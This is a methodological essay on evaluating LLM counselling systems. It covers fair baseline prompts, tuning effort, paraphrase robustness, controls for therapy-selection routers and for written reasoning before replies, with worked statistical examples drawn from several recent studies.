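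Reasoning about automatic thoughts seems unlikely to improve a model's Persian more than its counselling. A likelier explanation is the full system's rules for Persian style and checklists for catching clichés. Abbasi and Naderi describe nothing similar in the baselines, and such rules and checklists would probably help a small model write in Persian whatever its approach to therapy.

The simple prompt is therefore a fair example of what a developer might write in an afternoon, but a weak baseline for a finished system. Empathic Agents is a much stronger baseline because it draws on all three therapies and a lot of extra computation, which also means it can't show what therapy adds to empathy. The study gives decent evidence that the full system beats a naive prompt on a small model. To attribute that advantage to the reasoning paths, the study would also need to test the simple prompt with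 the same style rules and checklists. Abbasi and Naderi note that different prompt wording could change the results and that their ablations were not exhaustive.

### What both conditions should share

A developer should give both conditions everything that any counselling system would need. This applies to at least eight choices.

If the structured prompt describes "an experienced CBT therapist" and the baseline describes "a helpful assistant", the prompts differ in profession and experience as well as in whether they mention CBT. Using "an experienced counsellor" in the baseline removes most of the difference in profession and experience.

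Instructions to be encouraging or hopeful can lead a model to console people before it understands them. If only the structured prompt includes an instruction to be calm and plain, the baseline may lose the comparison because its responses are too effusive.

When Chiu and colleagues added a line to their prompt about asking more questions, the share of GPT-4's replies that asked about the client's experiences rose from 29.9% to 57.0%. Another line, about offering fewer solutions, cut problem-solving from 47.6% to 26.5%. Neither line specifies a therapy, so if only the structured prompt invites questions, the extra questions will be wrongly attributed to the therapy. The same lines worked less reliably on other models. GPT-3.5 asked more questions but offered almost as many solutions as before, while Llama 2 70B offered fewer solutions but asked no more questions. Developers should therefore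 check the transcripts as well as the prompt.

LLM judges often prefer longer replies, so different length limits for the two conditions can decide the result. Even the same limit may not be enough. Wang and colleagues told their models to avoid long responses, yet the replies were still about two to three times as long as those of human therapists in good sessions. Brevity can also be a counselling skill. *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of minimal responses in counselling, tests one prompt with no guidance on length and another that encourages very short replies while the client is still expressing feelings. A structured system with such a rule has an advantage that any baseline could be given too.

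Both prompts should contain identically worded instructions for asking about suicide and giving crisis contacts. Otherwise the structured system may score higher on safety only because its prompt includes a crisis line number.

Models imitate the length, layout and manner of the example replies in a prompt. If the structured prompt includes three examples, the baseline needs three that answer the same client messages with equal care but without the technique. Examples can also enter through the conversation history. In one of their tests, Chiu and colleagues had the model continue real sessions and mirror the style of the therapist's earlier replies, so even a plain prompt gave it a human therapist's replies to imitate.

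In Kiuchi and colleagues' study, only the structured prompt included an instruction to respond in Japanese. This probably mattered little because the client wrote in Japanese, but rules about politeness or natural phrasing could matter a great deal, as they may have in PsychoLexTherapy.

**Tuning effort.** Suppose a developer writes 40 drafts of the structured prompt, keeps the best, and compares it with a single draft of the baseline. Assume the two kinds of prompt are equally good on average, and scores vary between drafts with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best of 40 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the structured prompt would win by about 0.32 points on average. That would pass the 0.3-point threshold in the earlier example claim even if the therapeutic structure had no benefit.

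Equal effort means the same number of drafts, written by equally capable people and tested on the same practice clients with the same scoring. The final comparison should use new clients, because when a prompt is chosen for its score on the practice clients, that score is partly luck. It also helps if someone with no stake in the structured system writes the baseline. Developers should publish both prompts in full and state how many drafts each one took.

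### Three baselines for three questions

No single baseline can answer every question about a structured system.

| Baseline | How to write it | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No counselling prompt, or one that real users commonly write | The system improves on what people already have |
| Best generic prompt | The best prompt without a therapy method, found with equal tuning effort | The therapy component adds something that good general instructions don't |
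| Matched control | The structured prompt with its therapy content replaced by neutral text, and with replies of the same length and format | The therapy content itself, not the extra text or longer replies, produces the gain |

The default baseline matters most to someone deciding whether to switch from an ordinary chatbot. It goes out of date quickly, so it should use the models and prompts people use at the time of the study. The best generic prompt matters most to a developer, who could ship it right away for much less money. The matched control is for researchers who want to know why the system works.

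Length-matched controls are the hardest to write. If the structured prompt has 600 words on CBT, the control might have 600 words on clear writing and good manners. But irrelevant text can distract a model, which would make the control perform worse than a short prompt and make the structured prompt look more effective than it is. A developer can check for this by running the control with and without the irrelevant text, then rewrite that text if it lowers the scores.

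Matching reply lengths can also hide a real benefit of person-centred instructions. If the instructions help by making replies shorter, a control with equally short replies already has much of that benefit. Developers should therefore report the comparison both with and without matched lengths.

### A weak prompt and a fair one

Here is a weak empathetic prompt of a familiar kind:

> You are an empathetic AI assistant. Validate the user's feelings and reassure them that things will get better. Reply in one or two sentences. Do not act as a therapist.

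For a structured system with the role of "an experienced CBT therapist" and replies of 50 to 100 words, a fair version might be:

> You are an experienced counsellor talking with an adult by text. Be warm and calm, and use plain language. Show that you understand what the person means and how they feel before you offer anything else. Ask a question when the answer would help you understand, but only one at a time. Make a suggestion if the person wants one. Be honest, and don't agree with something just to be kind. Reply in the person's language, usually in 50 to 100 words.
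>
> [The same safety instructions as in the structured prompt]

The new role matches the structured one except that it leaves out CBT. The prompt now asks the model to show understanding instead of to "validate", because a model can validate a feeling without understanding what caused it. It also drops the promise that things will get better, because the model has no basis for it and a client who feels like a burden may find it dismissive.

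The line about questions lets the model ask what happened with the client's sister, and the limit of one keeps the reply from becoming an interrogation. The line about suggestions allows practical help without turning every reply into a list of tips. The instruction to be honest is there to keep the model from agreeing that the client really is a burden, and it belongs in the baseline because honesty is not specific to CBT. The length range comes from the structured system's replies in a pilot run, and the line about language applies to both conditions.

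The fair prompt also drops the ban on acting as a therapist, which would have discouraged ordinary good questions and might have led the model to refer the client elsewhere and end the conversation. It still leaves out everything the CBT condition is meant to add, such as identifying automatic thoughts, examining the evidence for them and setting homework.

### Testing paraphrases

A result that depends on the exact wording of one baseline is fragile. In psychological testing, two versions of a questionnaire that measure the same thing should give similar results, a property called parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats a model's sensitivity to trivial prompt changes as a failure of this property, and cites a study in which such changes could alter answers more than 70% of the time. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites performance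 swings of up to 45% between prompts with the same meaning.

Those are extreme cases, and they may partly result from how the answers were scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation between prompts came from rigid scoring methods that rejected correct answers if they were worded unexpectedly, and it shrank substantially when an LLM judged the answers. Counselling studies often use LLM judges, so prompt wording may affect their results less than it did in those extreme cases, but a developer can easily measure the effect.

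*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes measures of sensitivity and consistency under rewording, but comparing average scores is simpler for open-ended counselling replies. The developer writes roughly five paraphrases each of the baseline and the structured prompt, and someone else checks that each set keeps the same instructions. "Be kind and listen closely" can replace "listen closely and be kind", but adding "ask what led to the feeling" creates a new baseline. The developer then tests every version with the same clients.

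Suppose the five baseline versions score 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0, and the five structured versions score 4.0, 4.1, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3. The averages differ by 0.34 points. A study with one prompt of each kind could have found anything from no difference to 0.7, depending on which two it used. Treating the paraphrases as samples of possible wordings gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.54, so the advantage is probably real but might be small. Running the same prompt several times shows how much of the spread comes from chance rather than wording.

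Paraphrases should leave the averages roughly unchanged, but a new instruction can raise one score while lowering another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added the same general rules to prompts for two unrelated tasks on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B. The model's score for extracting information in a strict format rose from 4 to 22 out of 30, but its score for answering questions from supplied documents fell from 26 to 9. The same rules raised Llama 3 8B's score on the second task from 19 to 22. Commey also warns of a "prompt strawman risk", meaning that stronger baselines might have reduced or reversed some of these differences.

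Counselling instructions can conflict in the same way, because space in a short reply is limited. A model told to analyse a thought, find an alternative and recommend an action has fewer words left for the client's feelings. Du and colleagues suggest this is why a model with a CBT prompt scored about 1.38 points lower on empathic depth than their own fine-tuned model, although the difference in training may also have contributed. A baseline tuned only for empathy will probably score poorly on a scale of CBT technique, so developers should tune both prompts on the study's main measure and report the others alongside it.

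### Does a good empathetic prompt already contain therapy?

Someone might object that the fair prompt above is no longer a baseline, because it asks for counselling skills such as reflecting feelings and asking open questions. A structured system that fails to beat it may only have tied with a weaker version of the same method.

The objection is partly right, since a tie would not show that therapy is useless. But developers usually claim that their component improves a system, and someone who can get the same conversations from a paragraph of general instructions has no reason to add a router or a reasoning chain. Weakening the baseline until it no longer resembles counselling would produce a comparison that few developers or clients need.

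A prompt's wording is also a poor guide to how much therapy the client receives. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, the model with the best score on a CBT exam, 96%, was the weakest in practice and used Socratic questioning in only 7.4% of cases. Simply adding definitions of CBT strategies to other models' prompts did not change their behaviour. Developers should therefore count the techniques in both the structured system's transcripts and the baseline's.

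The overlap is most serious when the component under test is person-centred therapy, because a good empathetic prompt shares most of its aims. The developer can list the instructions that the orientation adds, such as giving no advice and letting the client choose the direction, and leave only those out of the baseline. The ablation then tests the narrower claim that these rules improve on ordinary good listening.

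## Testing the choice of therapy orientation

A router can help only if different clients do better with different therapies and the router can tell which client needs which. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that rival schools of therapy often leave patients "caught between warring models" when they should get the techniques that suit them. Trials that find rival therapies about equally effective don't rule out a benefit from matching, because they compare averages. Two therapies can have the same average result even if one works better for grieving clients and the other for self-critical ones.

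In the six conditions described earlier, condition 3 uses one named orientation for every client, and condition 4 adds routing, which picks an orientation for each client. Developers have mostly compared a system with its router to the same system without it instead.

### How TheraMind picks and changes a therapy

TheraMind makes choices on two timescales. At each turn, it picks a response strategy based on its labels for the client's emotion and attitude. If a client writes "I don't see the point of these exercises", the system might label the emotion as sadness at an intensity of 0.6 and the attitude as resistant, then reflect the feeling instead of pressing on with the exercise. In Hu and colleagues' simulated sessions, reflecting feelings made up 32.5% of the strategies, and inviting the client to take a new perspective made up 16.9%.

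The choice of therapy comes up once per session, when the system scores the current therapy and then keeps or replaces it. With the two functions written as words, the formulas are:

Eₖ = evaluate(Hₖ, Tₖ)

Tₖ₊₁ = select(Tₖ, Hₖ, Eₖ)

Here *H* is the full transcript of session *k*, *T* the therapy and *E* its efficacy score. An LLM makes the selection and no fixed score triggers a change, so two sessions with the same middling score can lead to different decisions. The system also scores its own therapy. If the evaluation step gives higher scores to talkative clients, the router will tend to keep whichever therapy makes them talk.

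Hu and colleagues tested TheraMind on 100 simulated clients, ten from each of ten problem categories, with six sessions per client. For the ablation, they compared the full system with four versions that each lacked one module:

| Module removed | Comparisons won by the full system |
|---|---|
| Memory | 75.00% |
| Treatment phase | 72.73% |
| Response strategy | 68.42% |
| Therapy selection | 66.67% |

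Therapy selection, which Hu and colleagues call the core innovation, has the lowest figure. They do not report how many comparisons each percentage is based on. If the full system won 12 out of 18, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 84%, which includes 50%, or no advantage. If it won 66 out of 99, the interval is about 57% to 75%, entirely above 50%.

It is also unclear how the version without therapy selection worked. If it kept the therapy chosen at intake for all six sessions, the ablation tests the value of switching therapies. If it worked without a named therapy, the full system's advantage could come from having any therapy at all.

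Hu and colleagues also cite TheraMind's flexibility score, which measures how well it adapts its methods over time, as direct confirmation that adaptive selection works. TheraMind scored 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 3, while its base model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 2.10 by itself. This gain of 0.19 is the smallest of the gains on the four multi-session measures. Coherence between sessions, which depends more on memory than on the choice of therapy, rose by 0.70.

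Two annotators with psychology training reviewed 68 exchanges and agreed with 95.6% of TheraMind's emotion labels, 94.1% of its decisions about memory and 85.3% of its response strategies. They did not check its choice of therapy. That check would have been easy to add, because six sessions with each of 100 clients produce 500 decisions to keep or change the therapy.

TheraMind did less well in an outside test. *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its own counselling agent with TheraMind and with Qwen3-Max, a general-purpose model. Two psychology graduate students gave average scores of 3.74 and 3.65 out of 5 to TheraMind's conversations, and 3.94 and 4.02 to Qwen3-Max's. The result is only weak evidence against routing, because the test compared complete systems and Yang and colleagues had little reason to tune a competitor. But it shows that a system with a router is not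 necessarily better than a strong model without one.

### Routing among advisers and past cases

In *AutoCBT*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a router that works within a single therapy, CBT. An LLM agent called the counsellor drafts an answer to a client's question, then decides whether to send it or ask for advice. It can consult any of five adviser agents, each responsible for one principle of CBT: empathy, identifying the key belief, challenging that belief, suggesting a strategy, and encouragement. After each round of advice, the counsellor decides again.

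The counsellor sometimes made poor routing choices, such as choosing to answer the client and ask for more advice at the same time, or repeatedly returning to the same adviser. Xu and colleagues added rules that treat a contradictory choice as a decision to finish and allow only one visit to each adviser. These fixed rules therefore made some of the decisions that readers might credit to the model's judgement.

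GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers on six criteria worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42:

| Model and language | No CBT prompt | CBT principles in the prompt | AutoCBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, Chinese | 32.30 | 36.46 | 37.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, English | 33.66 | 37.37 | 38.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, English | 34.81 | 36.72 | 37.33 |

Between 76% and 81% of the total gain came from putting the CBT principles in the prompt. The advisers added the rest but required several more model calls.

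Xu and colleagues also gave AutoCBT's drafting step the same prompt as the CBT condition, then compared its first drafts with its final answers. The final answers scored 1.18 points higher in Chinese and 0.80 higher in English. This is good evidence that consultation raises the score, since the question and the prompt stay the same. But it does not show that the counsellor consulted the right advisers. Asking all five every time, asking one at random, or telling the model to revise its draft might work just as well.

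The scoring favours advice of any kind, because five of the six criteria correspond to the advisers' five principles. When five psychology professionals picked the best of the three answers to each question, they too favoured AutoCBT, choosing its answer more than 70% of the time. This supports the whole procedure, but again not the choice of adviser.

PsyPARSE, by contrast, chooses between therapies. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PsyPARSE*, had an LLM turn Chinese counselling reports into a database in which each case has a client profile and tags for the therapy used. For a new client, the system looks for similar cases:

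similarity = α × (closeness in meaning of the two profiles) + (1 − α) × (overlap between the client's keywords and the case's therapy tags)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts. The system then scores the therapies used in the most similar cases:

therapy score = w₁ × (symptom match) + w₂ × (applicability)

Each therapy has an applicability value, calculated in advance from the reports, and the two weights set the balance between this value and the symptom match. The symptom match is the number of symptoms the client and the therapy share, divided by the number of different symptoms across both lists. If the client has four symptoms, the therapy addresses six, and three appear on both lists, the match is 3/7, or 0.43.

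In a further step called slow thinking, PsyPARSE plays out conversations with a simulated client under each remaining therapy and keeps the one that scores best. During the actual session, it also tries out four candidate replies at each turn. The ablation on DeepSeek-V3 forms a complete two-by-two design, with an LLM judge scoring each version out of 100:

| Version | Technical specificity | Fit to the client | Human-like quality |
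|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 75.69 | 80.51 | 85.60 |
| Slow thinking only | 76.82 | 82.95 | 92.19 |
| Retrieval only | 89.47 | 87.46 | 84.83 |
| Both | 95.50 | 95.72 | 94.90 |

Retrieval improved the fit to the client by about 7 points on its own and by nearly 13 when combined with slow thinking. The larger gain makes sense because the slow-thinking step compares the therapies that retrieval supplies.

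However, removing retrieval removes the therapy text as well as the matching. A model given a description of a technique will probably sound more technically specific, even if the description was meant for a different client. To separate the two effects, PsyPARSE could retrieve cases that match a different, randomly chosen client. Removing slow thinking doesn't isolate the choice of orientation either, because it also removes the testing of candidate replies.

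Wang and colleagues came closer to testing the choice of therapy when they varied how many rounds of conversation PsyPARSE simulated for each therapy before choosing one. The score for fit was 88.95 with one round, 95.72 with three and 93.53 with ten. Longer simulations may have led to better choices, but they also used more computation.

Routing can also appear helpful or harmful depending on which measure is reported. *MAGneT* (2025) uses several LLM agents to generate counselling dialogues together. Removing the agent that selects techniques lowered the scores for the client's bond with the counsellor and their agreement on goals, while removing the agent that plans the CBT raised both. For simulated clients with negative attitudes, however, removing either agent improved regulation of negative emotions.

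### What to compare a router with

If removing a router lowers a system's score by 0.3 points, the router may have chosen well. The score could also have dropped because the removal deleted the therapy text or left the system with a poor default. Or the router may have written an analysis of the client that improved the replies regardless of the therapy it chose.

To test the router's choice of therapy, a developer should run the router in every condition and pass its analysis of the client to the model. Each therapy's text should be similar in length and quality, so that the conditions differ only in which therapy's text the model receives.

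| Control | Who gets which therapy | What the router's win rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Every fixed orientation | All clients get CBT, then all get person-centred therapy, and so on | The router only beat a weak default |
| Best fixed orientation | All clients get the therapy that did best with practice clients | One well-chosen therapy would do just as well |
| Random choice | The software draws a therapy by lot for each client | Variety, or having any named therapy, produced the gain |
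| Deliberate mismatch | Each client gets the therapy expected to suit them least | The therapies are interchangeable, or the judge cannot tell them apart |
| Clinician's choice | Clinicians choose after reading the same intake profile | Ordinary clinical judgement would have chosen as well |

The best fixed orientation is the most important of these baselines for a developer, who could ship it without a router. It must be chosen using practice clients, because choosing it from the final scores would favor an orientation that scored well by luck and make the router look worse than it is.

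Comparing a router with uniform random assignment can overstate how well the router matches therapies to clients. If CBT is the strongest therapy on average, a router that picks it 80% of the time will beat uniform random assignment even when its choices have nothing to do with the client. Shuffling the router's actual choices among the clients fixes this, because it keeps each therapy's share the same and removes only the matching. For a system that switches therapies between sessions, each client can receive the whole sequence that the router chose for another client. This also controls for a judge that rewards any change of method as flexibility.

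Deliberately mismatching clients and therapy orientations tests whether the experiment can detect a bad choice. If mismatched clients score as well as matched ones, a tie between the router and random assignment provides little evidence about the router's skill. Deliberate mismatches are acceptable with simulated clients but would usually be unethical with people in distress.

Clinicians should choose a therapy independently, without seeing the router's choice, and the developer should report how often they agree with each other. If three clinicians name three therapies for the same client, no single answer is correct. Even when they agree, it is more useful to compare the resulting conversations, because the therapy they prefer may not be the one that helps most.

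Published case reports offer an easier substitute. The reports behind TheraMind's simulated clients record the counsellor's method, so Hu and colleagues could have added a version of the system that used it. *PsychEval* sorts 369 published cases by therapy. Of these, 148 are CBT, 50 each are psychodynamic, humanistic and postmodernist (a group that includes solution-focused therapy), 43 are behavioural and 28 combine several approaches. A router that always answered "CBT" would match 40% of these labels without any information about the client, so a developer who reports agreement with the labels should report that figure too. The labels may also reflect the therapist's training more than the client's needs.

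### An example with three groups of clients

Suppose a system serves equal numbers of self-critical clients, grieving clients and clients with a practical problem to solve. These are invented average ratings out of 5 for each therapy:

| | Self-critical | Grieving | Practical problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.93 |
| Person-centred | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.90 |
| Solution-focused | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.80 |

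The overall averages are close, as in many trials of human therapy, but the best choice differs in each group. A perfect router would average (4.4 + 4.2 + 4.0) / 3 = 4.20.

Now take a router that is right 60% of the time and splits its errors evenly between the other two therapies. Self-critical clients would average 0.6 × 4.4 + 0.2 × 3.8 + 0.2 × 3.7 = 4.14. The same calculation gives 4.02 for grieving clients and 3.86 for those with a practical problem, so the router averages 4.01 overall. Its reported gain depends on the comparison:

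| Comparison condition | Average | Router's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Worst therapy for each group | 3.67 | 0.34 |
| Solution-focused therapy for everyone | 3.80 | 0.21 |
| Random choice | 3.88 | 0.13 |
| Person-centred therapy for everyone | 3.90 | 0.11 |
| CBT for everyone | 3.93 | 0.07 |
| Perfect router | 4.20 | −0.19 |

All six figures are for the same router. If an empathetic prompt scored 3.6, the developer could also report a gain of 0.41 over that baseline, though 0.33 of it would come from using CBT with everyone.

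This router would need to choose the right therapy about 45% of the time to match giving everyone CBT. A random choice among the three therapies would be right a third of the time, so a router that was right 40% of the time would beat chance but still do worse than simply giving everyone CBT.

The mix of clients also matters. If half the clients were self-critical and a quarter came from each of the other two groups, CBT for everyone would average 4.05 and the 60% router 4.04. The same router can therefore help a service with an even mix of clients but add nothing where one group is much larger than the others.

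Before building a router, a developer can run the fixed orientations to see how much routing could improve scores. Here, perfect routing could add at most 0.27 points to CBT's score, so no router could reach the 0.3-point threshold from the earlier example claim. The client groups and the best therapy for each should again come from practice clients, because taking each test client's highest score would count lucky conversations as good matches and exaggerate the possible gain.

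### Rankings from simulated clients

*All Therapies Are Equal* (Liu, 2025), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared fixed orientations without a router. Liu prompted GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to deliver CBT, psychodynamic therapy, solution-focused therapy or narrative therapy, which helps people retell their life stories in a more helpful way. Liu tested each therapy with and without a theory-of-mind step, in which the model reflects on the client's state of mind. The resulting eight AI therapists held 240 sessions with scripted AI patients, or 30 each if Liu divided the sessions evenly.

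Solution-focused therapy improved projected scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, by about 4 points, significantly more than the other three therapies did. All four reduced immediate distress modestly and by about the same amount. The theory-of-mind step, a simple form of written reasoning, changed neither measure.

The depression result needs particular caution because Liu's figure is a projection. The PHQ-9 measures how often a person has had each symptom over the past two weeks, so one conversation can't change the true score. A solution-focused therapist asks about better days and small signs of progress, which fills the transcript with hopeful statements, and an LLM that predicts the client's future from that transcript may well predict improvement. Psychodynamic therapy is at a disadvantage in such a test because much of its work with relationship patterns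 takes place over many sessions.

None of the eight therapists used a plain empathetic prompt, so the experiment can't show whether solution-focused therapy works better than empathy alone. It also doesn't test routing, because finding one best therapy across all clients supports using that therapy with everyone.

Liu interprets the result as a sign that current LLMs are good at carrying out brief, rule-based therapies. That is plausible and would matter to real clients. Different therapies may get similar results with human therapists partly because people deliver each of them competently. A small model may be able to follow solution-focused instructions but do psychodynamic therapy poorly, in which case the ranking would reflect the model's skill at each therapy rather than the merits of the therapies.

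Repeating the experiment with different models would help separate these explanations. If solution-focused therapy loses its lead when another LLM plays the client, the lead probably came from how the first one responds to hopeful questions. If it loses its lead when another LLM plays the therapist, GPT-4.1-mini was probably just better at that therapy than at the others. If the lead remains after both changes, it would be worth testing with people, although LLMs that learned from similar text may share the same bias.

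The limited evidence from human users gives little reason to expect large differences between orientations. The website Mad in America reports on a trial that compared Woebot, an app based on CBT, with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a person-centred therapist by turning users' statements back into questions. The other two groups used Daylio, a mood-tracking app, or received educational material. ELIZA's users improved on all four outcomes over time and Woebot's only on anxiety, but the main analysis found no significant differences between the groups. Neither program is a modern LLM, and a trial can miss a small effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a difference between two simulated therapies will also appear with human users.

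A ranking of therapies based on simulated clients carries over to real people if the therapies' average effects on the simulated clients are in roughly the right order. A routing rule also requires that simulated grieving clients differ from simulated self-critical ones in how they respond to each therapy, in the same way that real people do.

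## Testing written reasoning before the reply

Condition 5 is the same as condition 4, except that the model writes an analysis of the client before each reply. The idea comes from mathematics and programming, where models solve more problems when they write out the steps first. It's less obvious why this should help in counselling, where there is no correct answer to work towards and a person in distress may need someone to listen more than they need a plan.

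### What a therapeutic chain contains

*PsychēChat* (2026), a counselling framework, has the model write its chain in the first person and in three steps. It tracks the client's emotions and what changed them, identifies the stage of counselling and suitable strategies, then drafts several replies and considers how the client might react and what could go wrong. For the sample message, such a chain might read:

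> The client moved from sadness to shame after mentioning the sister. It's too early to challenge the thought. Reassurance might sound as if I haven't listened, so I'll ask what happened. People who call themselves a burden are sometimes suicidal, so I should also ask about suicidal thoughts.

In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a counsellor's thoughts for motivational interviewing. The thoughts cover the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust, followed by a choice of strategy. In the training data, they average about 303 tokens, compared with 28 for the replies. PsyLLM's chains also contain notes on style, such as keeping the reply under 150 words and avoiding jargon.

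Any of this material could improve a reply. If the improvement comes from the word limit or the reminder about suicide, one line in the system prompt would produce it for much less money.

### Controls for a reasoning chain

Four conditions help narrow down the cause. Each uses the same model, prompt and clients as the full system and differs only in what comes before the reply.

| Control | What comes before the reply | What a win over it rules out |
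|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Nothing | The chain adds nothing |
| Filler | Meaningless text as long as the chain | Extra computation alone produced the gain |
| Generic reasoning | Ordinary step-by-step thinking of the same length, with no therapy method | Any careful thinking would do |
| Borrowed reasoning | A therapy chain written for another client | Therapy terms and reminders would do without an analysis of this client |

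Many current models reason by default, often out of the user's sight, so a no-reasoning condition that only leaves out the instruction to write a chain may still include a built-in one. The developer would then be comparing a built-in chain with a built-in chain plus a written one. The developer should turn off built-in reasoning in every condition and report the setting and the number of reasoning tokens used. If a model's reasoning can only be reduced, the condition should be called "low reasoning". The same applies to the empathetic-prompt baseline.

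**Filler.** Meaningless text written before an answer can help a model, so it can serve as a control for a therapeutic analysis. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), models did better with filler than when answering directly, and better still with ordinary written reasoning. The benefit depended on the type of filler and the task, and some fillers worked partly by changing the model's manner of responding. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a test in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked steps from 18% to 34%. An older experiment with rows of full stops found no benefit. These tasks have correct answers, so filler may do nothing for counselling, but the control is easy to run.

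The generic reasoning control needs to match the therapy chain in length, but *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out that a prompt for longer reasoning also changes what the model writes. A developer can instead generate several generic chains for each message and use the one closest in length to the therapy chain.

*Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought Elicits Daily Conversation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both kinds of reasoning as baselines for emotional support. One baseline makes a general plan, and another names the person's emotion before choosing a strategy. The MIThinker experiments show how much the choice can matter. With Llama 3 70B writing the replies, they gave these results:

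| What comes before the reply | Reflections per question | Replies consistent with motivational interviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a task description | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Generic step-by-step reasoning | 0.33 | 78.2% |
| A choice of counselling strategy | 0.42 | 86.7% |
| MIThinker's thoughts | 1.13 | 88.5% |

Generic reasoning achieved two-thirds of MIThinker's gain in consistency but almost none of its gain in reflections. Good sessions by human counsellors had 1.28 reflections per question. Choosing just a strategy before replying came within two percentage points of MIThinker on consistency. MIThinker was trained on human sessions, unlike the prompted systems in the other rows, so its advantage may come from that training as well as from the content of its thoughts.

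A developer could test whether the model uses its written reasoning by replacing it with reasoning about another client. For a client who feels like a burden, the developer could paste in the CBT reasoning for a client who dreads an exam. If the replies are just as good, the model is probably not using the details of the analysis. If they are worse, the mismatch between the two clients' problems may have confused the model. A fairer test also borrows reasoning from a client with a similar problem at the same stage of counselling. The developer should also compare replies that use the correct reasoning with replies that use none, because doing better than misleading reasoning doesn't show that correct reasoning helps.

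In every condition, the software should hide the chain from both the client and the judge. A client who reads "reassurance might sound as if I haven't listened" will respond differently to the reply, and a judge might give credit for a good intention in the chain that the reply does not carry out. The developer also needs to decide whether the model can see its own earlier chains. If it can, they act as case notes, and the experiment tests memory as well as reasoning.

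### Reasoning in three training states

In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) tested whether reasoning helps a small model deliver ACT. Mistral-Large, a much larger model, played both therapist and patient in 100 sessions and wrote reasoning before each of the therapist's replies. Another LLM checked the replies and sent poor ones back for revision. Tahir then reviewed the transcripts and kept the best 50, which supplied 1,250 training examples.

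The small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was tested in three states: untrained (as Meta released it), imitation-trained (fine-tuned to reproduce the examples), and preference-trained (trained to favour better replies over worse ones). Each state had a version with reasoning and one without. The untrained model reasoned because a prompt required a "thinking" part before the answer, while the other two had learned to reason from Mistral-Large's examples.

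Each of the six versions held 150 sessions of 25 turns with patients played by GPT-5 mini. All six met the same 150 patient profiles. A version of Mistral-Large, fine-tuned on human ratings, then scored the sessions for fidelity to ACT and for empathy:

| Training | Fidelity without reasoning | Fidelity with reasoning | Empathy without reasoning | Empathy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.26 | 26.87 | 5.45 | 5.29 |
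| Imitation-trained | 22.12 | 24.79 | 4.72 | 5.07 |
| Preference-trained | 29.48 | 29.56 | 5.76 | 5.68 |

Reasoning improved both scores of the imitation-trained model, and both improvements were statistically significant. It made no significant difference to either of the other two. That pattern alone doesn't show that the benefit depends on training, because one effect can pass the threshold for significance and another miss it when the two are nearly the same size. The interaction tests this directly. For fidelity in the imitation-trained and untrained models, it is

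(24.79 − 22.12) − (26.87 − 26.26) = 2.67 − 0.61 = 2.06

The uncertainty in the 2.06 estimate depends on how much scores vary after accounting for the version and the patient. Tahir reports this residual standard deviation as 5.71. The estimate combines four averages of 150 sessions each, so its standard error is 5.71 × √(4/150) = 0.93. The 95% confidence interval is 2.06 ± 1.96 × 0.93, or roughly 0.2 to 3.9.

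The benefit was therefore probably larger for the imitation-trained model, but the difference could be trivial or several points. The formula also assumes that all versions vary equally, but scores varied most for the imitation-trained model without reasoning. Allowing for that widens the interval to about 0.1 to 4.0. The contrast with the preference-trained model is clearer, at 2.59 points (interval 0.8 to 4.4).

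The averages matter more to a developer than the interaction. Imitation training without reasoning lowered fidelity by 4.14 points. Reasoning recovered about two-thirds of that loss, but the model still scored below the untrained one. A paper that tested only the imitation-trained model could accurately report that reasoning improves ACT, and its readers might not realise that the training had made the model worse.

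Tahir suggests that the imitation-trained model had learned the surface features of its examples and needed written reasoning to guide its replies. In the preference-trained model, having to write a plan may make replies more like lectures. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them. Also, only one of the imitation-trained versions was trained on Mistral-Large's reasoning, which might have improved its replies even when it wrote no reasoning first. Running that version with its reasoning switched off would help separate the effect of the training text from the effect of writing out the reasoning. Replacing the ACT reasoning with filler or generic reasoning would show whether the ACT content mattered.

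Another concern is that Mistral-Large both wrote the training data and served as the judge, and it may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Such a bias can't explain the whole pattern, because the imitation-trained model copied Mistral-Large most directly and scored lowest. But it could still exaggerate the benefit of reasoning if a Mistral-style chain leads to a Mistral-style reply. Using a judge from another model family would be a simple check. Tahir hid the reasoning from the simulated patients but doesn't specify whether the judge saw it.

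Still, the study kept the base model and the patients the same, so it provides fairly good evidence that reasoning does little for a small model that already performs reasonably well. The theory-of-mind step in Liu's thesis made no difference either. Tahir notes that larger models may benefit more from a reasoning chain.

### Choosing among three candidate replies

In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, Sinha and colleagues had models reason their way to three possible replies at every turn, one for each of the framework's strategies: validation and reflection, Socratic questioning, and an alternative perspective. The model then scored all three and sent the one that scored highest for moving the conversation forward. To write the replies, it received a breakdown of the client's thoughts and feelings, related clinical concepts, and guidelines for each strategy.

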